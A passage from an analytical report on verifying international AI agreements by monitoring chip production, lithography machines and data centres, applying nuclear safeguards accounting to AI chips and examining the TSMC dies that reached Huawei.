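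So the claim holds for today's chips, which nobody designed to fool inspectors. It would probably hold for some time after an agreement began, because a new design takes years, but MIRI's notes describe it as a snapshot. In the longer run, inspectors would be safer presuming, as on a CoWoS line, that every large die with extensive matrix circuits is for AI until its owner shows otherwise. Makers of gaming GPUs would then have to open their designs to inspectors or accept tracking of products that have little to do with the agreement.

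### What missile inspectors did at the gate

The best-known example of portal monitoring is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up a whole class of missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked very similar. The treaty allowed American inspectors to watch the plant's exits for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

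In Baker's account, about thirty monitors lived near each site and watched it around the clock without going inside. They had their own power system. A fence with sensors, or a system of cameras, motion detectors and lights, covered the perimeter. Anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, and the plant had to announce the departure in advance. At the gate the monitors looked at the object, measured its length, weighed it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. The rules also banned open underground passages and required notice of arriving helicopters and cranes.

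INF Treaty monitors could ignore most of the traffic leaving a missile plant because a missile is large. A 300 mm wafer weighs only about 130 g. A thousand wafers would fit in a van and could supply nearly 20,000 Rubin GPUs, at a yield of 65%. Inspectors at a fab would therefore have to account for every box that left, whatever its size. They could read the number that manufacturers engrave on each wafer and match it to the registered lot. An X-ray would not help much, because it could not easily distinguish a wafer of AI dies from one of phone dies. Packaged AI chips are heavier and easier to identify, so the INF method fits a packaging plant better.

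Baker's version would also monitor what goes into a fab, particularly chip-making machines, their components and construction materials. The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. Thirty at each of the roughly 21 logic, HBM and packaging sites would total about 630, although a large TSMC campus would need more than thirty because it has many more exits than a missile plant. By comparison, the IAEA already monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

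Monitoring one factory's gates cannot detect production at other factories. Years after the INF inspections ended, Russia developed a missile that violated the treaty, and the United States accused it about five years after development began. Baker thinks the Americans probably found out before the missile gave Russia a substantial advantage. He also notes that nobody may have been able to identify it as a violation until late in its testing.

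### On the road and in the rack

After packaging and final testing, each chip needs a serial number that is hard to copy. Wasil and colleagues compare this to an American law that requires companies to trace certain prescription drugs by the package. A number that appears only on the casing would be easy to transfer to a fake, so it should match an identity inside the chip. Even then, finding the right number in a declared data centre doesn't tell an inspector whether a copy of the chip exists somewhere else, so finding copies depends on the counts at the factory.

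MIRI's draft requires fourteen days' notice before any transfer of AI chips. The technical body must approve the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Baker adds GPS devices, cameras and security for the vehicles. Seals would show whether anyone had opened the boxes, but an inspector would need to have seen what went in.

Server assembly would complicate this, because a chip may move between a packaging plant, a test house, a module maker and a rack assembler before it reaches its owner. Companies would have to plan all the moves in advance, since waiting for one transfer to finish before announcing the next would add two weeks each time. Inspectors could not keep a permanent gate at each of the hundreds of factories involved, so they would have to rely on serial numbers, seals and occasional visits.

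At the data centre, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. If an owner had secretly removed 1% of 100,000 registered chips, checking about 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. An owner could claim that any missing chip had just left for another site, so Baker suggests a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and sending it on.

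The register in MIRI's draft covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, and parties update it every 90 days. Smaller groups of chips are allowed outside declared facilities. A thousand small buyers acting for one hidden owner could therefore collect the equivalent of 16,000 H100s without any of them having to register. The draft forbids this and calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Tracking every chip to its final owner, including small owners, would be more secure, and Article VI's wording about all new chips seems to support this.

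### Tracking the lithography machines

A monitoring body could keep a similar register of the machines that make the chips. Under Baker's scheme, states would report each machine's location, specifications and unique identifier. The register of EUV machines could start with ASML's sales records, which cover every one ever sold. Putting serial numbers on the main modules as well as on the machine would make it harder to build an unregistered machine from parts.

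Moving an EUV machine without ASML noticing would be very difficult, because taking it apart, shipping it and realigning it requires specialists. ASML's service reports could confirm where each machine is and roughly how much it has been running. There are about 360 machines, so inspectors could check every one each year. Random sampling would be a poor choice, because even eight missing machines would matter.

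Orders for spare parts provide a further check. The mirror that collects light from the tin plasma gets dirty and needs regular replacement. If a fab says a machine is idle but keeps ordering these mirrors, the machine is probably running. If it orders more than its registered machines should need, the extra parts may be going elsewhere. A government could plan ahead by stockpiling parts or stripping a retired machine, so the draft's oversight of closed plants should include their equipment. Baker also proposes cameras and portal monitoring at the most centralised suppliers, which would presumably include ASML.

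Tracking works less well for older DUV machines. ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell them, far more are in use, and there is a second-hand market with independent service companies. A fab that relied on DUV multi-patterning could be much harder to find from equipment records. Tracking a machine also doesn't show what it prints, because an exposure counter would record the same number for a wafer of phone chips as for a wafer of AI chips with the same number of layers.

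### Cameras, resident inspectors or on-chip devices

The proposals share many of these checks but differ on how to keep watch between checks. Cameras are attractive because they save inspectors a great deal of work. IAEA inspectors count the material in a store, seal it or put a camera on it, and treat the count as still valid if nobody has touched the material. An IAEA text quoted in MIRI's draft mentions more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The method would suit a vault of HBM stacks or finished chips, but it would be less useful on a production line, since a camera cannot show what is printed on a die.

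Baker would put cameras in data centres, warehouses, vehicles and plants that destroy chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also want inspectors to count the chips in data centres and then install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Baker and colleagues treat cameras in data centres as a supplement and rely more on random checks of where chips are and who owns them, from manufacture to destruction. They suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt.

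That exemption looks risky if developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, a possibility that Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They propose putting purpose-built verification hardware into data centres and setting up another data centre, trusted by all sides, where computers can check sensitive records without revealing them. They think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It would check only the computations on known chips, so inspectors would still need something like production monitoring to show that there are no other chips.

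Wasil and colleagues describe continuous monitoring, with inspectors present at all times, as an option for both data centres and chip factories. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first have continuous access to data centres. The draft cites as a precedent the two resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator places at every commercial nuclear power plant. Baker would station people at a chip factory's exits and carry out short-notice inspections inside at random times. A resident inspector would see little by walking around a factory, because robots carry the wafers between machines in closed boxes, but could talk to the staff. Baker and colleagues point out that a large violation needs many accomplices, any of whom might report it or reveal it in an interview.

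On-chip devices would need the least access. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. If a server receives the answer after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. An answer after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. Network delays make it seem farther away than it is, but no delay can make it seem closer. The chip signs its answers with a secret key so that no other device can reply for it. Anyone who extracted the key could leave a small computer near the server to answer while the chip was in another country.

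Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could protect such a key against a government. They cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break the security module in Intel processors, despite its high security certification, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to MIRI's draft, secure mechanisms are likely to take two to five years to develop. Until then, the draft's plan relies on physical access to the chips, or on switching them off where verification is impossible.

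Factory inspections would still be necessary with on-chip devices. Someone would have to confirm that every new chip contained the device, and a chip from an unmonitored production line would not have one.

### Protecting trade secrets

Inspections would expose valuable information. Counting the wafers that enter a test floor and the working dies that leave it would reveal the yield. Lot records show how many chips each customer has ordered, mask files contain the whole design, and a walk through the fab might reveal which machines the fab uses and in what order.

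Nuclear inspectors have handled similar concerns about secrecy for decades. Under the US–Soviet treaties, escorts accompanied inspectors everywhere, and the host controlled their movements, supplied some of their equipment and examined the rest. Inspectors could test equipment against known standards to check that the host had not tampered with it. The INF monitors learned very little about how the Soviets built missiles because they stayed outside the factory fence. For chips, keeping inspectors at the exits of the packaging plants would protect most process secrets, but they would know less about the earlier stages of production.

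Mask files could stay with their owner. The fab would give inspectors a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. If a dispute arose, the owner would open the file in front of inspectors, who could check that it produced the same code.

Confirming that a finished chip matches its file is harder. Baker and colleagues describe removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip has up to a hundred layers, so a quick check might use a hundred copies and strip each one down to a different layer. At $30,000 a chip, that is $3 million for one design, not counting the microscopes. The comparison also requires access to the design, though the team suggests technologies that would let inspectors test the design without seeing all of it. They also note that much of the design information for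 leading AI chips has reportedly been stolen already, so a limited disclosure may do less harm.

The yield could be kept confidential in a similar way, with a computer that both sides have examined. It would take the wafer count, the die count and the scrap count, and show inspectors only whether they agreed. Some wafers break and some dies get lost, so the computer would have to allow a margin of error. With a margin of 0.5%, a company that processed 10,000 wafers of 60 dies could hide 3,000 dies, enough for 1,500 Rubin GPUs, without triggering an alarm.

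## Could counting components reveal chips that were never declared?

Any count has some margin of error, and a cheat can hide chips within it. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem since the 1970s, and their calculations apply quite well to chips. They can be used to estimate how many chips could go missing before anyone could be confident of a violation. That number depends mostly on whether inspectors can see the factories' own records or have to estimate production from outside.

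### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

A material balance compares what a plant should contain with what inspectors find there. They call the difference *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a packaging plant starts the month with 5,000 HBM stacks, receives 80,000, records 78,400 as used and has 6,500 left at the end. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 100 stacks, enough for about a dozen AI chips with eight stacks each.

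A positive MUF does not prove theft. In 2003 Japan reported that its Tokai plant, which extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel, had recovered 206 kg less over about 25 years than the fuel should have contained. Officials later explained all but 59 kg, mostly by finding that more plutonium had gone into the waste than they had assumed.

Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF error alone could produce. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the MUF when nobody is stealing. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645*σ*, they will raise a false one 5% of the time. Stealing an amount *D* raises the expected MUF by *D*. For a 95% chance of an alarm, *D* has to be at least

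1.645*σ* + 1.645*σ* = 3.29*σ*.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much material matters. The IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

Large plants cannot pass this test through accounting alone. The plant Japan has been building at Rokkasho should separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at this type of plant, so *σ* for a full year is about 80 kg. A yearly balance would then reliably detect only thefts of about 260 kg or more, which is over thirty significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants therefore also balance the books more often and rely on cameras, seals and a constant presence.

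Reactor fuel is much easier to account for, because it arrives as numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, and the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. An inspector inside a chip factory could count chips the same way. An outside analyst has only sales figures and capacity estimates, and so faces errors more like those at Rokkasho.

No agreement has set a significant quantity for AI chips, but one can calculate it from the training limits in treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four that set a strict limit on the arithmetic operations in a training run: 10^24 in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in another proposal and 10^27 in two more. The number of chips needed to reach a limit of *F* operations in a time *T* is

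*N* = *F* / (*r* × *u* × *T*),

where *r* is the chip's peak speed and *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. With *u* = 0.4 and *T* = 90 days, 10^24 operations take about 320 H100s, 10^25 take 3,200, and 10^27 take 320,000. The proposals therefore differ by a factor of a thousand in how accurate the count has to be.

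### Estimating production from company accounts

Epoch AI estimates the world's quarterly output of logic wafers, packaging wafers and HBM (the last by value), and how much of each goes to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It does this without access to the factories, so its method is a fair guide to what a government could learn without inspections, although intelligence agencies would have other sources.

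Epoch estimates logic wafer production from TSMC's accounts, which list revenue by process node. It divides that revenue by the price of a wafer to get the number TSMC sold, then divides by TSMC's share of world capacity to get the world total. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers was $8.01 billion, or about 400,000 wafers at Epoch's median price of $20,000. If TSMC has 90% of capacity, the world made about 445,000.

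TSMC does not publish its prices, so Epoch uses a range of $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer. It also uses a range of 85% to 95% for TSMC's share. Across these ranges, the same revenue could correspond to between 383,000 and 554,000 wafers.

Epoch compared its estimates of TSMC's wafer shipments with those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch's were higher by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4% in the four quarters of 2025. Epoch suspects the difference comes from assuming a fixed price per wafer, since TSMC charges customers different amounts and the average price changes as newer versions of the process take over. The estimates agree well enough for studying the industry but not for finding undeclared chips. The gap over the year is 93,000 wafers, equal to about a quarter of all the leading-edge wafers that the four AI chip designers used. Logic wafers are also a poor place to look for missing AI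 chips because so few of them are for AI.

For packaging, Epoch takes analysts' estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of each year, in wafers per month, and assumes that capacity grew linearly between them. This gives the number of wafers TSMC could have processed, so actual output was lower if some lines stood idle.

Epoch estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one company's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron's HBM revenue was a little over $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and grew by nearly 50% in the next quarter, to about $1.5 billion. If Micron had 21% of the market, as Counterpoint's figures for around that time imply, the whole market was worth about $7.1 billion. With a 19% share, it would be $7.9 billion, which is also Epoch's estimate for the second quarter. A two-point error in the surveyed share therefore changes the total by about 10%. Epoch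 trusts its annual totals more because they match Micron's published market totals of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

Estimates of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are also in dollars, but inspectors would want to count stacks. Without knowing the price of each generation, they couldn't tell whether a higher estimate reflected higher prices or more output.

Epoch then has to match each chip with the quarter in which its parts were made. It assumes that packaging and HBM come about 8 weeks before the finished chip is sold, with a range of 6 to 10 weeks for packaging. For logic, its methodology uses 10 weeks, its *FAQ* on chip components gives 12, and an earlier estimate used 16.

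These lags matter a lot while production is growing, because moving a twelve-month window one month later replaces its oldest month with a much busier one. For packaging in 2025, this raises the year's total by about 30,000 wafers. The lag ranges from 6 to 10 weeks, a spread of almost a month, so it alone makes the total uncertain by nearly 30,000 wafers.

### What is left over

The other half of the balance is how many components the known chips used. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue and prices, then works out the parts in each chip. It also has to add chips that the designers made but did not sell. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips in 2025 after the US government restricted their export to China. Epoch divided this by its estimate of what an H20 cost to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000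 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Counting only sales would have missed both groups, which total more than a million chips.

Epoch subtracts the four designers' use from total supply and labels the remainder "Other". This remainder is the nearest public equivalent for AI chips of "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in nuclear safeguards. It includes chips from companies Epoch does not track, idle capacity, suppliers' stocks, and Epoch's own errors.

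In one case, the remainder seems to reflect real shipments to Chinese companies. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the world's HBM, worth $2.65 billion, did not go to the four designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that December, just before American export controls on HBM took effect. At 16 GB a stack and $12–15 per GB, those stacks would be worth $1.3–1.7 billion, at least half of the remainder. The remainder fell to 15% in the following quarter.

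This is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because the unexplained share of HBM was around a third throughout 2024. The four designers used between 64% and 68% all year. The dollar value of the remainder jumped, but so did that of the whole market. Epoch could identify the stockpile because the industry was already talking about it. If Samsung and its customers had kept the sales secret, a remainder of 36% would not have stood out from earlier quarters.

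About 13% of packaging capacity in 2025, or more than 80,000 wafers, was unaccounted for. Public data don't show how much of that capacity sat idle and how much was used for chips.

### How many chips could the uncertainty hide?

Epoch AI previously estimated that the packaging supply behind chips sold in 2025 was 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, a range of 45,000. Suppose an agreement had been in force, TSMC's customers had declared all their chips correctly, and a monitoring body had only Epoch's estimate to check the declarations against.

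The full width of the range is the right number to use here. Epoch reports its results as 90% intervals. If this range is also a 90% interval and the errors follow a normal distribution, it extends 1.645*σ* on either side of the middle, so its width is 3.29*σ*. This is the smallest diversion that the alarm test above would catch with 95% probability.

To turn wafers into chips, one has to know how many packages fit on a wafer and how many of them work:

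packages = wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield.

The number of packages per wafer depends on the chip, so Epoch calculates it for each chip. Its method lays out the logic dies and HBM stacks, at 11 by 11 mm per stack, and counts how many of the resulting rectangles fit on a 300 mm wafer. An H100 has one large die and space for six stacks, and about 29 fit. Nvidia's B300, the main AI chip of late 2025, has two large dies and eight stacks. It covers about 52 by 55 mm, so only about 16 fit.

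Epoch puts the yield of the older type of CoWoS, used for the H100, at 95–99%. It assumes a somewhat lower yield for the newer type used for the B300, and 90% seems a reasonable guess.

- If the missing wafers all carried H100s, 45,000 × 29 × 0.97 gives about 1.27 million chips.
- If they all carried B300s, 45,000 × 16 × 0.90 gives about 650,000 chips. Each does roughly 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so they are worth about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

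Outside estimates could therefore miss 1.3 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents in one year. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million for all its work at the end of 2025. The hidden chips would number at least four times as many as a run of 10^27 operations needs, and thousands of times as many as MIRI's limit allows.

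The true uncertainty may well be larger. The straight-line calculation gives about 540,000 wafers for the period if it uses only the low estimates of CoWoS capacity, and about 620,000 if it uses only the high ones. That gap of 80,000 wafers would nearly double the number of chips that could be hidden.

Comparing Epoch's estimates with other analysts' gives some idea of their accuracy. Epoch estimates that Google's chips used 81,000 packaging wafers in 2025. Global Semi Research estimated 80,000, while JP Morgan estimated 96,000 for Google's partner Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. The gap for this one designer is a third as wide as Epoch's range. The estimates for Nvidia and AMD are closer. But agreement between analysts is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them probably hear the same rumours from the same suppliers.

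A mistake in the method would be harder to notice than random error. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that its Nvidia model used higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025, so it underestimated the number of chips until Epoch found the bug. All three component estimates depend on the same chip sales figures, so an error in those figures would shift all three in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal it.

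The calculation shows only that outsiders could not use the production estimates to rule out the theft of a million chips. Such a theft would still be difficult, because TSMC would have to package the chips and leave them out of its accounts or disguise them, and thousands of people would handle them.

### What the plants' own records would add

Access to TSMC's packaging plants would remove most of this uncertainty. Inspectors would know how many wafers the plants processed instead of how many they could have processed. They would get the exact number of packages on each wafer from the design and the yield from the test results. They would also know the time lags, because the records give a date for every step.

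The main difficulty is counting work in progress. According to Epoch AI, chips spend about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. At 70,000 wafers a month, around 130,000 wafers' worth of chips are at these stages at any moment, nearly three times the 45,000 in the worked example. Inspectors would have to count unfinished packages at every site on the same day. Otherwise a manufacturer could move packages between sites and have them counted twice.

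Component records can help reveal undeclared chips because each chip needs a fixed set of parts. For example, 1,000 packaging wafers of B300s have room for 16,000 packages, which need 32,000 logic dies and 128,000 HBM stacks. If 90% of the packages work, the plant ships 14,400 chips and has 1,600 failures. Component counts do not catch every way to cheat.

| Method of cheating | Effect on the component counts | What would expose it |
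|---|---|---|
| The plant runs ten extra wafers without recording them | 320 dies and 1,280 stacks too few in stock | Comparing the fab's and memory makers' shipments with the plant's use |
| The fab and a memory maker supply an undeclared packaging plant | Shipments exceed what declared plants received | Auditing the fab and the memory maker |
| The plant reports a yield of 88% instead of 90% | None | Examining the 1,920 packages it calls failures |
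| The fab, the memory maker and the plant all falsify their records | None | Interviews, or independent counts at the exits |

Counting parts works best against hidden packaging, because TSMC could not change the HBM makers' records.

If a plant falsely reports working chips as failures, its component counts still match, because the hidden chips used exactly the parts it recorded. Inspectors therefore have to examine the scrap, as they would at the fab. This is easier for packages than for bare dies. A failed package contains eight memory stacks with their own identification numbers, so an owner hiding a working one would need a convincing substitute with the right numbers inside it.

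A 0.5% margin for losses and mistakes in the component count would be small enough for a limit of 10^27 operations but far too large for 10^25. If all of the roughly 600,000 packaging wafers behind 2025's chips had carried B300s, TSMC would have shipped about 8.6 million chips. The margin would then cover 43,000 chips, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a fifteenth of what the outside estimate could miss. Reaching 10^27 operations takes 320,000 H100s, but 10^25 takes only 3,200. To catch a diversion of 3,200 H100-equivalents, the margin would have to be about one chip in 6,000, and MIRI's limit of 10^24 would need one in 60,000.

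Inspectors can do a little better by adding up the monthly figures over a year. Suppose a plant's monthly MUF has a standard deviation of *m*, purely from random mistakes. Over a year the mistakes partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √12 × *m*, or about 3.5*m*. A thief who takes the same amount *d* every month takes 12*d* in total. Setting 12*d* = 3.29 × 3.5*m* gives a *d* of about 0.95*m*, the smallest steady monthly theft that inspectors would reliably detect over a year. A theft in a single month would have to be 3.29*m* to be detected as reliably. This method doesn't work for errors that always go in the same direction, as at Tokai, and a three-month training run could finish well before the year is up.

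For strict limits, the only good method is to account for every package by its own number, as inspectors do with nuclear fuel assemblies, and to investigate each one that goes missing. The task is large but not unreasonable, since UPS delivers more parcels in a single day than TSMC would have shipped B300s in that year.

### The chips that already exist

A material balance also requires a figure for the opening stock. For chips, this is everything that companies made before monitoring began, and any error in it carries over into every later balance. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors analysed samples and found that it had separated plutonium several times. They never established how much plutonium it had, although they could monitor the declared plant.

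*How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch's count of 20.2 million chips in existence at the end of 2025, of which 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch can name. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known. The survey assumes that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

The survey calls these "chips", but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, and 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million. The difference matters to anyone who has to find the chips, because the number of physical chips depends on the model. In Epoch AI's sales table, 215,200 of Nvidia's older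 A100s count as 67,855 H100-equivalents. A missing million H100-equivalents could therefore be more than three million A100s or a little over 400,000 of Google's newest chips from 2025.

Calling these chips "traced" is generous, because Epoch AI estimated who bought them from financial data and did not find them in data centres. Nvidia says that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five biggest customers, and Epoch AI divides this among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, for example, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from about 11% to 13%, because the lower figure implied that Meta had spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips. That difference is well over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

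Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership says that the headline figures exclude unsold inventory, so they would not include Nvidia's 700,000 H200s, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The figures do include smuggled chips, since somebody bought them, but list them under the wrong owner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap amounts to material unaccounted for (MUF) between the two countries. Epoch AI also cites Bloomberg's reporting on a Singaporean cloud company that seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

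Many chips are also waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were running. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, at server makers or in unfinished data centres. An opening declaration that covered only data centres would miss several times the suspected million, even if nobody were hiding chips.

The count needs updating because the stock is growing so fast. It tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. Epoch AI reports that additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate has held, 2026 will add about 33 million, and the total had reached around 42 million by the end of September. More of the stock now has a known location. The survey cites an Epoch list of data centres that housed 15% of the total, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put its coverage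 at 44%, across 86 sites, in September 2026. The data behind Epoch AI's ownership shares only run to the end of 2025, when five American companies held 71%.

Inspectors could get a more accurate total by auditing past production as well as new production. Most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% interval spanning a factor of two. Shipping records from Nvidia, TSMC and the others would replace those estimates with counts. Inspectors would need only a few years of records, because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock. But the records would identify only the first buyer of each chip.

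### Does the unknown stock become less important?

One hope is that time solves the problem, as new, monitored chips outnumber the old ones and the old ones wear out. If *U* is the unknown stock at the start, *s* is the fraction of it still working after some years, and *S* is the total stock by then, the unknown share is

*U* × *s* / *S*.

The table starts with 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which one million (5%) are unknown. It assumes that the unknown chips have the same mix of ages as the rest and that monitoring catches every new chip. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, so the table shows both ends of that range.

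| Production after 2025 | Chip life | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 6 years | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 3 years | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Stays at the 2025 level | 6 years | 3.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Stays at the 2025 level | 3 years | 2.9% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Stops completely | 6 years | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With fast growth, the unknown share falls below 1% within two years. But an agreement that limits AI development might also limit chip production, as MIRI's draft allows, and the share would then fall much more slowly. If production stopped, the share wouldn't fall until the chips wore out. It could even rise, because owners of declared chips scrap them when they become uneconomic, while someone with a secret stock they can't replace has good reason to run it gently and repair it. Hidden chips may therefore last longer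 than three to six years.

The share matters much more if the worry is that a hidden project will overtake everyone else than if it is that someone will train a forbidden model at all. On the same assumptions as before, a million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, which is three times the loosest of the four limits, and they could still do so in 2028 if they were still working. However, the owner would also have to hide the data centres.

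The size of the unknown stock depends on when monitoring starts. At the growth rates above, the world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If 5% of those were unknown, an agreement that began then would have 2.7 million missing at the start instead of one million.

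## What happened when export controls relied on the same few suppliers?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China by regulating the same few companies that a treaty would monitor. The results are the closest thing so far to a test of such monitoring.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. It requires a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, usually measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

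TSMC is Taiwanese, so American law would not normally apply to it. But under the bureau's foreign direct product rules, a foreign factory that uses American technology, software or tools may need an American licence to sell what it makes. Every advanced fab uses such tools. The US also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which such goods cannot be sold without a licence. It added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2019, and in 2020 extended the foreign direct product rules to chips for the company. TSMC then stopped supplying Huawei.

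Export controls cover the same suppliers and products as treaty monitoring would, but they require much less of the suppliers. A foundry has to know who its customer is and whether the chip exceeds the performance threshold. There are no on-site inspections and no register of chips, and a foundry can make millions of chips below the threshold for most customers without reporting them. China hasn't agreed to any monitoring, so nobody can check what happens to a chip once it arrives there. Export controls are easier to enforce in one respect, because TSMC gains little from helping Huawei, while treaty inspectors would have to allow for a government that tells its own fabs to cheat.

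### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, ordered large 7 nm logic dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. In autumn 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910-series AI chips and found a TSMC die inside, the one TSMC had been making for Sophgo. TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo and began working with the Commerce Department on the case. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei, but the US put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

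Estimates of the number of dies differ. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* identified the officials as Taiwanese. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the number at more than 2.9 million.

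TSMC's possible fine gives a rough check on how many dies it made for Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the fine could exceed $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, although the Commerce Department had not yet taken official action. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million. Huawei's die covers about 6.7 cm², and about 80 fit on a wafer. At the defect rate of a mature process (*D* = 0.05), about 72% of them work, or 57 per wafer. Making 2.9 million dies would therefore take about 50,000 wafers and, at roughly $10,000 per 7 nm wafer, cost about $500 million. Two million dies would cost about $350 million, too little for a $1 billion fine. The yield and the price are both guesses, so this is only weak evidence for the higher figure.

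SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 of Huawei's 910B chips, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. Notebookcheck puts a 910C at about half the performance of an H100. If Huawei used all the dies to make 910Cs, it would have the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, more than twice what a 90-day training run of 10^27 operations would need.

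### What TSMC could have noticed

TSMC held most of the evidence. It knew the process node and the area of the die, which together imply about 60 billion transistors. It had the mask files, in which a specialist could probably have recognised circuits for matrix arithmetic. It had made Huawei's original Ascend chip before 2020, so it had an older Huawei design to compare with the new one. Its records showed that a little-known customer was spending hundreds of millions of dollars and that the dies were shipped unpackaged, for somebody else to finish.

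None of these facts was proof. Sophgo sold its own processors, and 50,000 wafers were perhaps 2% of TSMC's 7 nm output over those two years, so the order would not have stood out in the fab's totals. Tom's Hardware points out that a foundry can't tell from a design who drew it or who will use the chip, but adds that such an expensive design from a company connected to bitcoin mining should probably have raised alarms.

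TSMC's count of the dies was probably correct by the standards of a treaty register. The fab made them openly and sold them to a paying customer, so a material balance there would have shown nothing missing. But the product and its buyer were falsely described. Inspectors would have done better to follow the dies to the plant that joined them to HBM, where they could have recognised an AI chip. Because the dies went to China, this would work only if China belonged to the agreement or if the rules forbade sending bare dies to countries outside it.

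The diversion also came to light only after TSMC had made most or all of the dies, when TechInsights found one in a chip that Huawei was already selling. A treaty body could copy this check cheaply by buying chips on the open market and opening them up, but this would not help with chips that their owner never sells.

TSMC has since become more careful. In early 2025 it ended its relationship with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations.

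### A presumption instead of a promise

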